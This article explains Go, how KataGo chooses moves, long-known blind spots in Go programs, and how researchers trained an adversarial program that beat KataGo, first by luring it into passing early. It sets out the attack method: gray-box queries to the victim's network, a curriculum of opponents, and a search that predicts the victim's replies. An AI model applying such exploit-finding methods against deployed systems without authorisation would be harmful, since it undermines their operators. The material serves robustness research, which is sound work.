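# Blind spots in superhuman Go programs and what they taught players

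## Go, its strongest programs, and what superhuman play means

Go is a two-player board game from ancient China. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Computer programs overtook the best professionals in the years after 2016, and players now study with them. In 2022 researchers trained another program, a very poor Go player by ordinary standards, that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. It won by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) described the method, and people soon learned to use it themselves. To explain why this surprised so many people, this section covers the basics of Go, roughly how the programs pick their moves, and what people meant when they called those programs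 superhuman.

### The game

The board has 19 by 19 lines. Players place stones on the crossings, called points, and Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, though they can be removed. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, fit the complete rules into ten short sentences, and most computer Go uses some version of them.

Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty, and a group with no liberties left is removed from the board. A single black stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, which are the points above, below, left and right of it. If White has stones on three of them, White can capture the black stone by playing on the fourth. If Black plays there first, the two black stones form a group with three liberties, all next to the new stone, and White must fill all three to capture it. The same rule applies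 to large groups, so a player who fills the last liberty of a forty-stone group removes all forty stones.

Some groups are permanently safe from capture. For example, Black might have four stones in a line on the second row, starting from the left edge, in the bottom left corner of the board, and two more beneath them, on the second and fourth points of the bottom row. These six stones form one group around two separate empty points, called eyes, at the corner and the third point of the bottom row. Even after filling every outside liberty, White would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, and can play only one stone at a time. A white stone in the corner would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black still has the other eye. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains the safety of two eyes in the same way, saying that the first of the two plays would be self-capture,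 so White can never make the second. A group with only one eye can be captured, because White can fill the outside liberties and then play in the eye. That move is legal because it takes the group's last liberty and captures it.

A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. It is unsettled if its fate depends on who moves next. Players rarely finish capturing a dead group. They leave it on the board and treat it as lost, so much of the skill in Go is knowing what would happen if someone played it out.

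A capturing race occurs when two neighbouring groups each lack two eyes and neither can escape, so each can survive only by capturing the other. In simple cases, the players can tell who will win by counting liberties. A group with five liberties beats a group with four whoever moves first, but if both have four, the player to move wins.

In a position called ko, Black can capture a single white stone, White can capture straight back, and the two could repeat this forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. The player must first move somewhere else, usually making a threat too big to ignore, and may retake the stone afterwards. A broader rule, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

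A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones surround. White also gets komi, a bonus for moving second that is typically 7.5 points. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The strict rules for computers do not include this step, so stones that a person would call dead can still count for their owner unless the opponent has captured them.

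When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. Under American Go Association rules, the komi also drops to half a point. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional with a nine-stone handicap would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### From AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, learned at first from records of human games. It beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 and then, in March 2016, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned entirely from games against itself. It beat an earlier AlphaGo 100–0, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025). DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play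 with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

Others rebuilt these systems publicly. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Leela Zero relied on volunteers who donated time on their graphics processors (GPUs), while Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. ELF OpenGo then won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

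KataGo, created by David Wu, came next and needed far less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported that it passed ELF OpenGo's strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. Wu released the code and the trained networks, and volunteers later continued the training on their own machines. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the best network of 2022 took at least 15,881 GPU-days, some thirty times the original run.

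### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in a board position and has two main outputs. The policy assigns each possible move a probability, which is higher for moves that look more promising. The value is an estimate of who will win. A program can play straight from the policy without any search, and modern KataGo networks play rather well that way.

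The search improves on this first impression. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, and at every branch it follows the move *c* with the highest score:

score(*c*) = V(*c*) + 1.1 × P(*c*) × √N / (1 + n(*c*))

Here V(*c*) is the average value of all the positions examined so far after move *c*, P(*c*) is the policy's probability for that move, n(*c*) is the number of times the search has taken it, and N is the sum of n over all the moves available at that point. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there.

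Suppose the search has made 100 steps. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 50% and 80 of those steps. Move B has an average value of 0.50, a policy probability of 10% and only 5 steps. A scores 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 and B scores 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68, so the next step goes to B, even though A looks better so far. The second term in each sum is a bonus for moves the search has tried less often, but it also scales with the policy probability. A move with a policy probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of only about 0.01 even if the search has never tried it, so the search may not try it for a very long time.

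At the end of its search, KataGo generally plays the move it has searched most. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move. With one visit, the program doesn't search and relies only on its network's initial evaluation. More visits make it stronger, but eventually each move takes longer than most people are willing to wait.

The search depends on the network, which learns by self-play. KataGo began with random moves and played games against itself, using the search on every turn. From these games, the policy learned to imitate the search, so that the network would immediately suggest moves that had taken the search longer to find. The value learned to predict which player would win. A better network improves the search, which then produces better games for the network to learn from. Wu's main training run used about 4.2 million games.

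Two of KataGo's refinements are relevant to blind spots. It mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each full training search, so that unlikely moves are occasionally tried. It also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. Wu reasons that a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas errors in the ownership prediction do. In theory, a network that kept misjudging whether a big group was alive should get a very clear correction, at least if such groups came up in its games.

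### Putting a number on superhuman

KataGo has not played thousands of serious games against the world's best professionals, so people infer from ratings that it is superhuman. The usual scale is Elo, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 91% when *d* is 400.

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength on a human rating scale by comparing it with ELF OpenGo, which had a 20–0 record against humans using 80,000 visits per move. They assumed that ELF OpenGo at this setting would beat the strongest living player, rated 3845 on the Go Ratings site, at least 90% of the time. This gave it a rating of at least 4245, and they rated its final version 150 points higher. The original KataGo of 2019 was slightly stronger than that final version when both used 1,600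 visits, so they gave it the same 4395 rating at 80,000 visits. They then ran 3,200 games between the original KataGo with 1,600 visits and the 2022 network, which they call Latest, with no search. Latest won 27. From these results, they estimated that Latest without search would be rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional.

From there they added search. For this 2022 network they place the superhuman threshold at about 128 visits per move.

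Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give a lower figure of 64 visits, but for two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. They used the highest human rating on record by May 2024, 3877, as the standard for comparison.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Estimated rating | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Latest) | 1 | 2738 | Wang and colleagues |
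| 2022 (Latest) | 8 | 3063 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 (Latest) | 512 | 4500 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 64 | 3951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 | 64 | 3967 | Tseng and colleagues |

The two thresholds are roughly consistent. Between 8 and 512 visits, the 2022 network gains about 240 points each time the visits double, which would put it near 3780 at 64 visits, a little below the best humans. The later networks are stronger with the same amount of search.

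The 2024 estimates reuse the figure of 2738 from the earlier chain, so they share its errors. That chain is uncertain because a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and because only two of the four professionals ranked in the world's top five. But at 240 points per doubling, even an error of a couple of hundred points would only move the threshold from 128 visits to 64 or 256, so a program running at thousands of visits, let alone millions, would still be above it.

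The more interesting weakness is that ratings place every player on a single scale. They assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Wang and colleagues themselves call this assumption critical. If it fails, a rating of 4500 is a poor guide to how a player will do against one particular opponent.

### Average case, worst case

A rating measures average-case performance, which is how well a player does against the opponents and positions it ordinarily meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best able to beat it. The distinction would hardly matter for a perfect player, but any other player can do much worse in the worst case than on average. A long record of wins over strong players is evidence mainly of average-case performance.

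Game theorists measure a player's worst case by exploitability. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. A player's exploitability is how much more than that value the best possible opponent can get. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks at random with equal chances has zero exploitability, since no opponent can do better than break even. Someone who always plays rock may win often against people who favor scissors, but is as exploitable as a player can be.

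Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute the best possible opponent for a program. But the results of any actual opponent give a minimum for the program's exploitability. If two perfect players swap colours evenly, each wins half the games. A program that loses nine games in ten to an opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.4 wins per game, and a cleverer opponent might beat it more often.

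Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of non-transitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Wang and colleagues used non-transitivity to test what counts as an attack. A program that beats KataGo could simply be better at Go, which would reveal no particular flaw in KataGo. If it beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo easily beats, it must be exploiting a specific weakness.

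There were good reasons to expect self-play to leave few blind spots. The opponent in self-play is always as strong as the learner, and when one side finds a trick that wins, the other side's loss becomes training data. Easy exploits should therefore disappear early. Image-recognition systems offered some support by analogy, since training them on inputs designed to fool them makes them harder to fool. Search was a second safeguard because looking ahead can correct the network's initial errors.

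Theory also gave reason to expect that self-play would make a program hard to exploit. In an idealised form of self-play, each side keeps choosing the best reply to the average of everything the other has played so far. In two-player games like Go, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. A player using an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

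Real training only resembles that ideal. KataGo's network learns from a moving window of recent games, and its replies improve on its current play but fall short of best replies. In a non-transitive game, this kind of training can cycle. A learner that learns only to beat its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycling should fade as players improve, because games like Go become more transitive at higher skill levels. If so, cycles would be a problem for beginners but not for KataGo, which was long past that stage.

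### How players saw the programs

Just after losing to AlphaGo 4–1 in 2016, the professional Lee Sedol said the program was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

Three years later Lee had changed his mind. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that he could never be at the top even if he became the best human player, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." According to CNN (2019), he said his one win against AlphaGo, the only game it ever lost in competition, was probably due to a bug. He was about to play a match against HanDol, a South Korean program that had already beaten the country's top five players, and he expected to lose the first game even with a two-stone head start.

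Taken literally, "cannot be defeated" is a statement about the worst case. Lee's evidence was a record of matches in which strong players had tried to beat the programs by playing good Go, and his conclusion was reasonable on that record. He had also lost the pleasure of playing. In a 2024 interview, which Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* summarised, he said that people used to feel awe at creativity, originality and innovation, and that much of it had vanished since AI arrived.

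## Weak spots players and developers knew before 2022

Lee Sedol's one win against AlphaGo, which he may have attributed to a bug, was also the first public sign of how badly such a program could misjudge a position. Over the next six years, players and developers found several more weak spots. They patched most of them, usually by giving the program help from outside ordinary self-play. One failure, involving rings of stones, stayed unpatched because hardly anyone ran into it.

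### Move 78

Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo in the fourth game of their March 2016 match. AlphaGo was ahead when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones in the middle of the board on move 78. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo's policy had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote during the game that the program went wrong with its reply at move 79. Its estimate of its chances of winning was about 70% at that point and did not fall sharply until around move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of poor moves and eventually resigned.

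The search was unlikely to spend many visits on a move with such low odds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this version of AlphaGo had learned partly from 30 million positions from human expert games. A policy that starts by imitating experts will probably give low odds to a move that few experts would find.

DeepMind's remedy was to build new versions. AlphaGo Master played 60 games against top professionals without losing, and AlphaGo Zero then learned without any human games. But DeepMind never released any of these programs, so outsiders could not test them for similar failures.

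### Ladders and liberty counts

A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Suppose a white stone has one liberty left. White adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and Black fills one of them, leaving White with one again. The players can repeat this diagonally across the whole board. If the white stones run into the edge or into black stones, Black captures them all. If they reach another white stone, they usually escape, and Black is left with a long string of weak stones.

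In a ladder, neither side has much choice of moves, so a person can follow the zigzag by eye. Ladders were surprisingly hard for the programs. Facebook AI (2019) wrote that ELF OpenGo, like AlphaZero, "never fully masters" them.

ELF OpenGo's developers tested it on 100 ladder positions at different stages of training. The program learned ladders very late, got worse at them for a while each time the developers reduced the size of its learning steps, and still made mistakes near the end of training. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 search steps per move helped, but some mistakes remained. Players discussed the results on the Life in 19x19 forum in a thread called *Elf OpenGo paper released*.

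KataGo gets around the problem with a hand-written routine that reads out ladders and supplies the results as part of the network's input. The 2019 network takes in 18 yes-or-no facts about each point on the board. Three of them mark stones that a ladder could capture, now or on either of the last two turns, and a fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Another three mark stones with exactly one, two or three liberties. These help with a related failure, in which a program occasionally fails to detect that the next move will capture a very large group.

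Wu presented these inputs as a way to speed up learning. In a two-day test, a version of KataGo that lacked both the inputs and two small shortcuts for finishing games was 161 Elo points weaker.

Wang and colleagues, who compiled a list of known failures largely from discussions with Wu, consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo. They add that the method only works for flaws someone already knows about and can write a routine for. The liberty marks also stop at three, so the network must work out any higher count, such as twelve, for itself.

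Networks without such help are still poor at recognising ladders. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million human games and tested them on this task. A conventional network was right 59% of the time. The other, with added components that let distant points on the board exchange information directly, was right 80% of the time, which is much better but still poor for a beginner's tactic.

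### Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger

The Flying Dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is a joseki, a standard sequence of opening moves in a corner. It develops after one player invades the corner at the point on the third line from both edges. The sequence is extremely complicated, and some variations require very unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage.

Self-play is a poor way to discover such moves, because the search rarely tries anything the policy rates as very unlikely. *Flying dagger tesujis*, a forum post from New Year's Day 2021, covered some of the surprising tactics and described certain lines as "outright blind spots" for programs trained without aid.

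Nobody could write a simple routine for this opening as they had for ladders, so KataGo's developers changed the training games. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which 5–10% of the training data involved positions from human games and other outside sources. Self-play started from these positions, sometimes with a hint, a possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played out the games itself and learned from the results, so a bad hint would not necessarily teach it a bad move.

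The developers hoped that the new networks would play the Flying Dagger much better, but warned that they might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play because they had more kinds of shapes to learn. KataGo's training history describes the results as mixed. The main 40-block network gained 74 points on the project's internal rating scale in the three weeks before the experiments began, reaching 1687 after 117 days. About four weeks later, its rating was 1690. However, these ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would barely reflect an improvement in positions that KataGo seldom reaches on its own.

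Developers also have to repeat the repair for each new program. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reviewed a game between the professional Ryan Li and a newer network trained without KataGo's hand-made positions, and found that the Flying Dagger weakness had apparently come back. The opening still appealed to human challengers, and Shin Jin-seo used it against KataGo in 2026.

### A problem from 1713

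Wu had already tried a more extreme version of this training in 2019, using the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups fight with no margin for error, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, reported that every earlier program had almost completely failed to understand the problem. The post also called large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes "known weaknesses of current otherwise superhuman bots", and said that people could sometimes outplay the programs in those positions.

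KataGo trained for a week on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of its games starting from positions in the problem, most of them taken from earlier human attempts at a solution. It wasn't told which moves people thought were best. By the end it was sensitive to differences of a single liberty in the main fights, and it had found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered and suggested three new ones. The best human line had Black winning by three points, while KataGo's had White winning by one or two.

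The training only partly fixed this problem and left the general weakness in place. According to *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021), a website by people who study the problem, human analysts found a way to trick KataGo using three kos at once. A version with further training from December 2020 was still vulnerable in one variation, so that position got extra training too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still describes attempts to analyse the problem with such programs as inconclusive.

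### The two-headed dragon

Players use the name "two-headed dragon" for a ring of stones that lives with two eyes that would normally be unreliable. Suppose a black ring around some white stones is made of two curved groups that meet at two empty points, with black stones on every side of each point. Normally a meeting point like this is an unreliable eye, because White can attack one of the groups from outside until Black has to fill the point to save it. In the ring, however, both groups touch both points. A white stone played on one point would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because each black group would still have the other point as a liberty. The ring is therefore alive.

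If Black's stones form one unbroken ring, they are a cyclic group, meaning a large group that connects back to itself. A cyclic group still needs eyes or liberties to be safe, like any other group.

The programs were bad at telling whether such rings were safe. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread about the 2022 attack, Wu, posting as lightvector, said he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and that they too had "tons of trouble with cyclic groups". He said that two-headed dragons, like ladders, often cause such programs to misjudge positions. In a separate discussion he added MiniGo, another public program built on AlphaZero's method, and said that all three massively misjudged these positions, as KataGo did. He had entered the test positions by hand and gave no error rates, so this is an expert's report rather than a measured result. Still, the three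 programs had trained independently of KataGo, so a bug in KataGo's own code is an unlikely cause. Wu suspects that the networks count the same liberties repeatedly as they go around the ring.

Before 2022 nobody had fixed the way programs misjudged cyclic groups. For the Flying Dagger, developers could collect variations and start games from them, but Wu said that natural examples of cyclic groups were hard to find. He guessed that large cyclic groups whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. In top professional play a notable case comes up only every few years, and commentators usually treat it as news. A program could therefore misjudge every case with almost no effect on its rating.

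### From bad positions to lost games

Knowing that a program misjudges a position isn't enough to beat it, because the opponent still has to steer the game into that position. Mirror Go is an old way to try to shape a whole game without memorising particular sequences. One player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board and hopes that the symmetry eventually causes trouble. It occasionally beats programs, but over a long game they usually happen to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry. An automated version that Wang and colleagues tried against KataGo did poorly once KataGo had even four visits per move.

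Around the same time, two other research groups were looking for failures systematically. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. They used a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 visits, to check that the stones left the chances of winning nearly unchanged. They then looked for cases where the program under test misjudged those chances by at least 50 percentage points, or chose a move that lowered its own chances by at least that much.

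In one example, Black could kill a large white group with a single move, and KataGo found it. When two irrelevant stones were added, KataGo saved four black stones elsewhere instead.

When KataGo played without search, the method found a way to add two stones that caused a serious error in KataGo's value estimate in every game tested, and a losing move in 92% of them. With 50 visits of search, the figures were 58% and 68%, but that test covered only 19 games. A game counted as a success if the method found even one failure among its altered positions, which averaged about 600,000 per game, so KataGo's error rate on a typical altered position would be far lower. Fifty visits is also fewer than Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo needs to be superhuman.

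Amateur players confirmed that the program's mistakes were obvious when it played without search. When it did search, they could identify only 70% of its supposed mistakes as wrong.

The larger limitation is that an opponent can't add stones to the board at will. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no systematic way to guide a program into the positions they found. Wang and colleagues also objected that the altered move history makes it look as if KataGo had just played a poor move. They added that someone who could dictate KataGo's moves would have much easier ways to win.

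In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues (2022) trained a program that had to beat a fixed opponent by playing ordinary moves. Their method, approximate best response, uses the fixed program's own policy to predict its replies. Against a private copy of AlphaZero, the new program won 90% of games when AlphaZero used no search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. AlphaZero's exploitability was therefore at least 0.4 wins per game without search and at least 0.15 with 800 visits.

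How impressive that is depends on the strength of the AlphaZero copy, which had never played KataGo or a person. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength at 800 visits in several ways, and the estimates ranged from roughly the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The program was private, so outsiders couldn't run it to test its strength themselves.

Wang and colleagues used a similar training method in 2022, but against a public program that used far more search. Their program steered whole games towards large cyclic groups and won by capturing them, without repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Wu said nobody had automated playing for such positions before. The researchers learned of this weakness in Go programs only after their own program had found it.

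## Training a program to beat KataGo, and the passing trick it found first

The researchers' first successful program, in the autumn of 2022, beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. Many Go players dismissed this as a trick with the scoring rules, and they were partly right. The researchers' attempt to rule out the trick led directly to their second successful program, which was trained by the same method and won by capturing rings.

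### What the attackers allowed themselves

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained one program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. Gleave had already led similar work on simulated robots, but those victims were well below human level, so a very strong player might not have had the same weakness. Michael Dennis, another of the researchers, had constructed a board position that caused KataGo trouble, which inspired the project.

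The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The victim was frozen, so it never learned from its losses. The attackers could give the victim's network any position and read its outputs, but they didn't let themselves use its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They call this gray-box access. KataGo's weights are public, but because the attackers didn't rely on them, their method should also work for someone who can run a commercial program without being able to look inside it.

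The researchers measured success by the adversary's win rate and by how much training it needed. Under the second measure, training a better version of KataGo for longer would not count as success.

### Learning from a much stronger opponent

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method the researchers call victim-play. The adversary's network trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it.

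The adversary's network started with random weights. The attackers could not start from a copy of KataGo because they had no access to the victim's weights, and they also thought a random start would make training more likely to find weaknesses than to produce a stronger ordinary player. The network was also small, needing about one forty-eighth as much computation per position as the largest victim network.

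A program that starts out playing randomly loses every game against KataGo and learns little about what to do differently. Self-play avoids this because both sides are always equally strong. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, a 2023 article from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, compares the losing program to a person learning Go, who would get stuck if the only available opponents were world champions.

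The adversary kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point at the end of the game, so it could learn even from lost games. The researchers also gave it a curriculum of steadily harder opponents. KataGo's developers had published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an old one and move on to a later one once it won more than half its games.

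In the first attack, the curriculum had six networks, all playing without search. It began with the strongest of KataGo's medium-sized networks and ended with Latest, the strongest network of 2022 with a reliable rating. A later attack began with a much weaker network, worked up to Latest, and then gave Latest more and more search.

### Searching with the victim's own moves

The adversary also searched before each move, and here the researchers had to change KataGo's method. The rule KataGo uses to choose a branch of the tree, given in the first section, is called PUCT. When the searching program is to move at position *x*, it follows the move *c* with the highest

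V(*c*) + α × P(*c*) × √N(*x*) / (1 + n(*c*))

As before, V(*c*) is the average value after the move, P(*c*) is its policy probability, n(*c*) is the number of times the search has taken it, and N(*x*) is the sum of n over all the moves at *x*. The constant α, which was 1.1 in the earlier example, sets the size of the bonus for less-searched moves. For an untried move, KataGo sets V(*c*) to the average value for *x* minus a penalty, which grows as the search tries more of the moves with high policy probability.

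When the opponent is to move, the search follows the move with the lowest

V(*c*) − α × P(*c*) × √N(*x*) / (1 + n(*c*))

V(*c*) is always from the searching program's point of view, so good moves for the opponent lower it. The probabilities P(*c*) still come from the searching program's own policy, so PUCT treats the opponent as a copy of the program. That is correct in self-play but badly wrong in victim-play, because the adversary would be planning for an opponent that plays like the adversary rather than like the victim.

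Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) fixes this. MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, the general name for this kind of search. In the basic version, A-MCTS-S, the search stops using PUCT at the victim's turns. It sends the position to the victim's network and picks a move at random, using the probabilities in the victim's policy. At its own turns, the adversary follows the move with the highest

V\*(*c*) + α × P(*c*) × √N\*(*x*) / (1 + n\*(*c*))

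The stars mean that the averages and counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. This is probably because the adversary's network trains only on its own turns, so its value estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable, while a finished game doesn't need an estimate.

Suppose the adversary is considering a quiet move, and the victim's policy gives an 80% probability to passing in reply. If the victim passes, the adversary can pass too and win. Any other reply wins for the victim. An ordinary search would soon find the good replies and concentrate on them, so the move's average value would fall towards zero. A-MCTS-S would follow the pass in about 80 of every 100 tries, so the average would settle around 0.8, which is the correct estimate against this victim. The search can therefore exploit mistakes that a sensible opponent would never make.

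After the search, the adversary picks its move at random, with probabilities proportional to n\*(*c*)^(1/τ). Lowering the constant τ, called the temperature, makes it pick the move it searched most more often. If two moves have counts of 150 and 50, it picks the first 75% of the time when τ is 1 and 90% of the time when τ is 0.5.

A-MCTS-S has an obvious flaw. If the victim searches before it moves, its first impression is a poor guide to what it will play, and the adversary will expect too many mistakes. The researchers tried other versions that predict the victim better at a higher price:

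| Version | How it predicts the victim's move | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Uses the victim's policy for the position as it stands | One network evaluation |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does | Up to 8 evaluations |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs a complete search for the victim | As many evaluations as the victim has visits |

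A-MCTS-R can match the victim's real search exactly, apart from random variation. But against a victim with 128 visits, each prediction takes about 128 times as much computation as in A-MCTS-S, and the adversary needs one at every victim turn in its search tree. Wang and colleagues used it mainly to see how much the adversary could gain from better predictions. They also proposed training a separate network to imitate the victim, which would take less computation to run, but their design needed the victim's weights.

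Little of the method was new. Approximate best response, which Timbers and colleagues had used against AlphaZero, also put the opponent's policy into the search. Wang and colleagues wrote that their method was not a major conceptual breakthrough and that the results were striking largely because the attack was so simple.

### How the first adversary won

The first adversary this training produced, the pass-adversary, beat Latest in 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) when Latest played without search. Training it took about 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the researchers' minimum estimate for training KataGo. The adversary trained on about 92,000 games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

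The adversary takes one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then scatters weak stones through KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo passes instead, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

The adversary wins because the strict Tromp-Taylor rules for computers leave dead stones on the board. Suppose the adversary is Black and the game ends after 150 moves with no captures, so each side has 75 stones. Black's corner contains 60 empty points bordered only by black stones. The other 151 empty points lie in areas that border both colours, because of the scattered black stones, and count for neither side. Black scores 75 + 60 = 135. White scores 75 plus the 6.5 points of komi used in these tests, or 81.5, and loses by 53.5.

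Human players would count this differently. If they agreed that 50 of the black stones were dead, they would remove those stones and give White the points they had occupied, along with the 151 empty points. White would then win 282.5 to 85.

On Reddit, a reader asked why the rules gave Black the corner when White could capture everything there if Black kept passing. Gleave replied that the corner counted for Black only because it contained no white stones. Even one dead white stone there would have kept the corner from counting as Black's territory, and White would have won on komi.

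KataGo's network did not detect the danger it was in. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's final move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% near the end, close to its actual win rate of 98.8% in the sample, so even a small neural network can learn to judge these positions. KataGo probably misjudged them because it had seen very few like them in self-play.

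The trick doesn't take much skill, either. The researchers wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge as possible. When Latest played Black without search, this program beat it in 45% of games. The program's wins came mostly from komi, so it almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. The older network at the start of the curriculum was even worse at passing. Without search, it lost every game to the edge program and to another that played random legal moves anywhere on the board.

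The pass-adversary was otherwise very bad at Go. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a news summary of the work, reports that it lost to a member of the project who had never played Go. That person also tried to copy its strategy against KataGo and failed. The pass-adversary had also specialised in beating its last training opponent. By the end of training, it won only about 22% of its games against the older network it had first trained against.

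### What search did to it

The first reports made the trick sound much more powerful than it was. The early draft gave the adversary a 54% win rate against Latest with 64 visits, which the researchers considered close to the level of the best humans. A workshop version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reported a win rate of more than 80% against KataGo when it used enough search to be near-superhuman.

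Wu could not reproduce this. Commenters in a LessWrong thread on the paper relayed his finding that the network alone was vulnerable, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing in the published positions. One commenter had the impression that Wu considered a bug in KataGo's code for automatic matches a plausible explanation.

The figures in the later version of the paper are far closer to Wu's experience. Using A-MCTS-S, the pass-adversary won all 160 games against Latest without search, but only 15.3% when Latest had 8 visits. A-MCTS-R, which needs more compute, raised the win rate against 8 visits to 87.8%, but won only 8% of games against 16 visits. Giving the adversary more search didn't help. The trick was harmless to anyone using KataGo normally, with hundreds or thousands of visits.

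### The argument about scoring

The draft appeared at the start of November 2022, and Go players soon complained about it. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one contributor wrote that the researchers had "just beat the server, or the ruleset". The server doesn't offer Tromp-Taylor rules, and every ruleset it does offer lets players remove dead stones before counting. On the Life in 19x19 forum, another player joked about beating KataGo the same way, by announcing after the game that it had been Gomoku, where five stones in a row win.

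Some players had also seen the trick before. A former moderator of the Online Go Server recalled that a cheater had found a way to make a program pass too early and used it from several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected programs for a few days until their owner fixed them.

Some people objected that KataGo had trained under different rules and was being penalized for playing correctly by those rules. Others accepted that the rules were the same but thought a loss under rules no human uses was meaningless.

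KataGo would also have lost the disputed games under its training rules. The first objection was understandable, because those rules did modify Tromp-Taylor to let a player leave dead stones on the board in some areas without losing points. But the exception covers only areas surrounded by pass-alive stones, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. The six-stone corner group with two eyes in the first section is an example. The stones around KataGo's large area in the disputed games were not pass-alive, so the exception did not apply.

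The researchers had also used this modified version of the rules in their tests. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and Wu estimated that 10–20% of its training data used these or nearly identical rules. KataGo has a setting that makes it pass sooner to please human opponents, but the researchers had turned it off.

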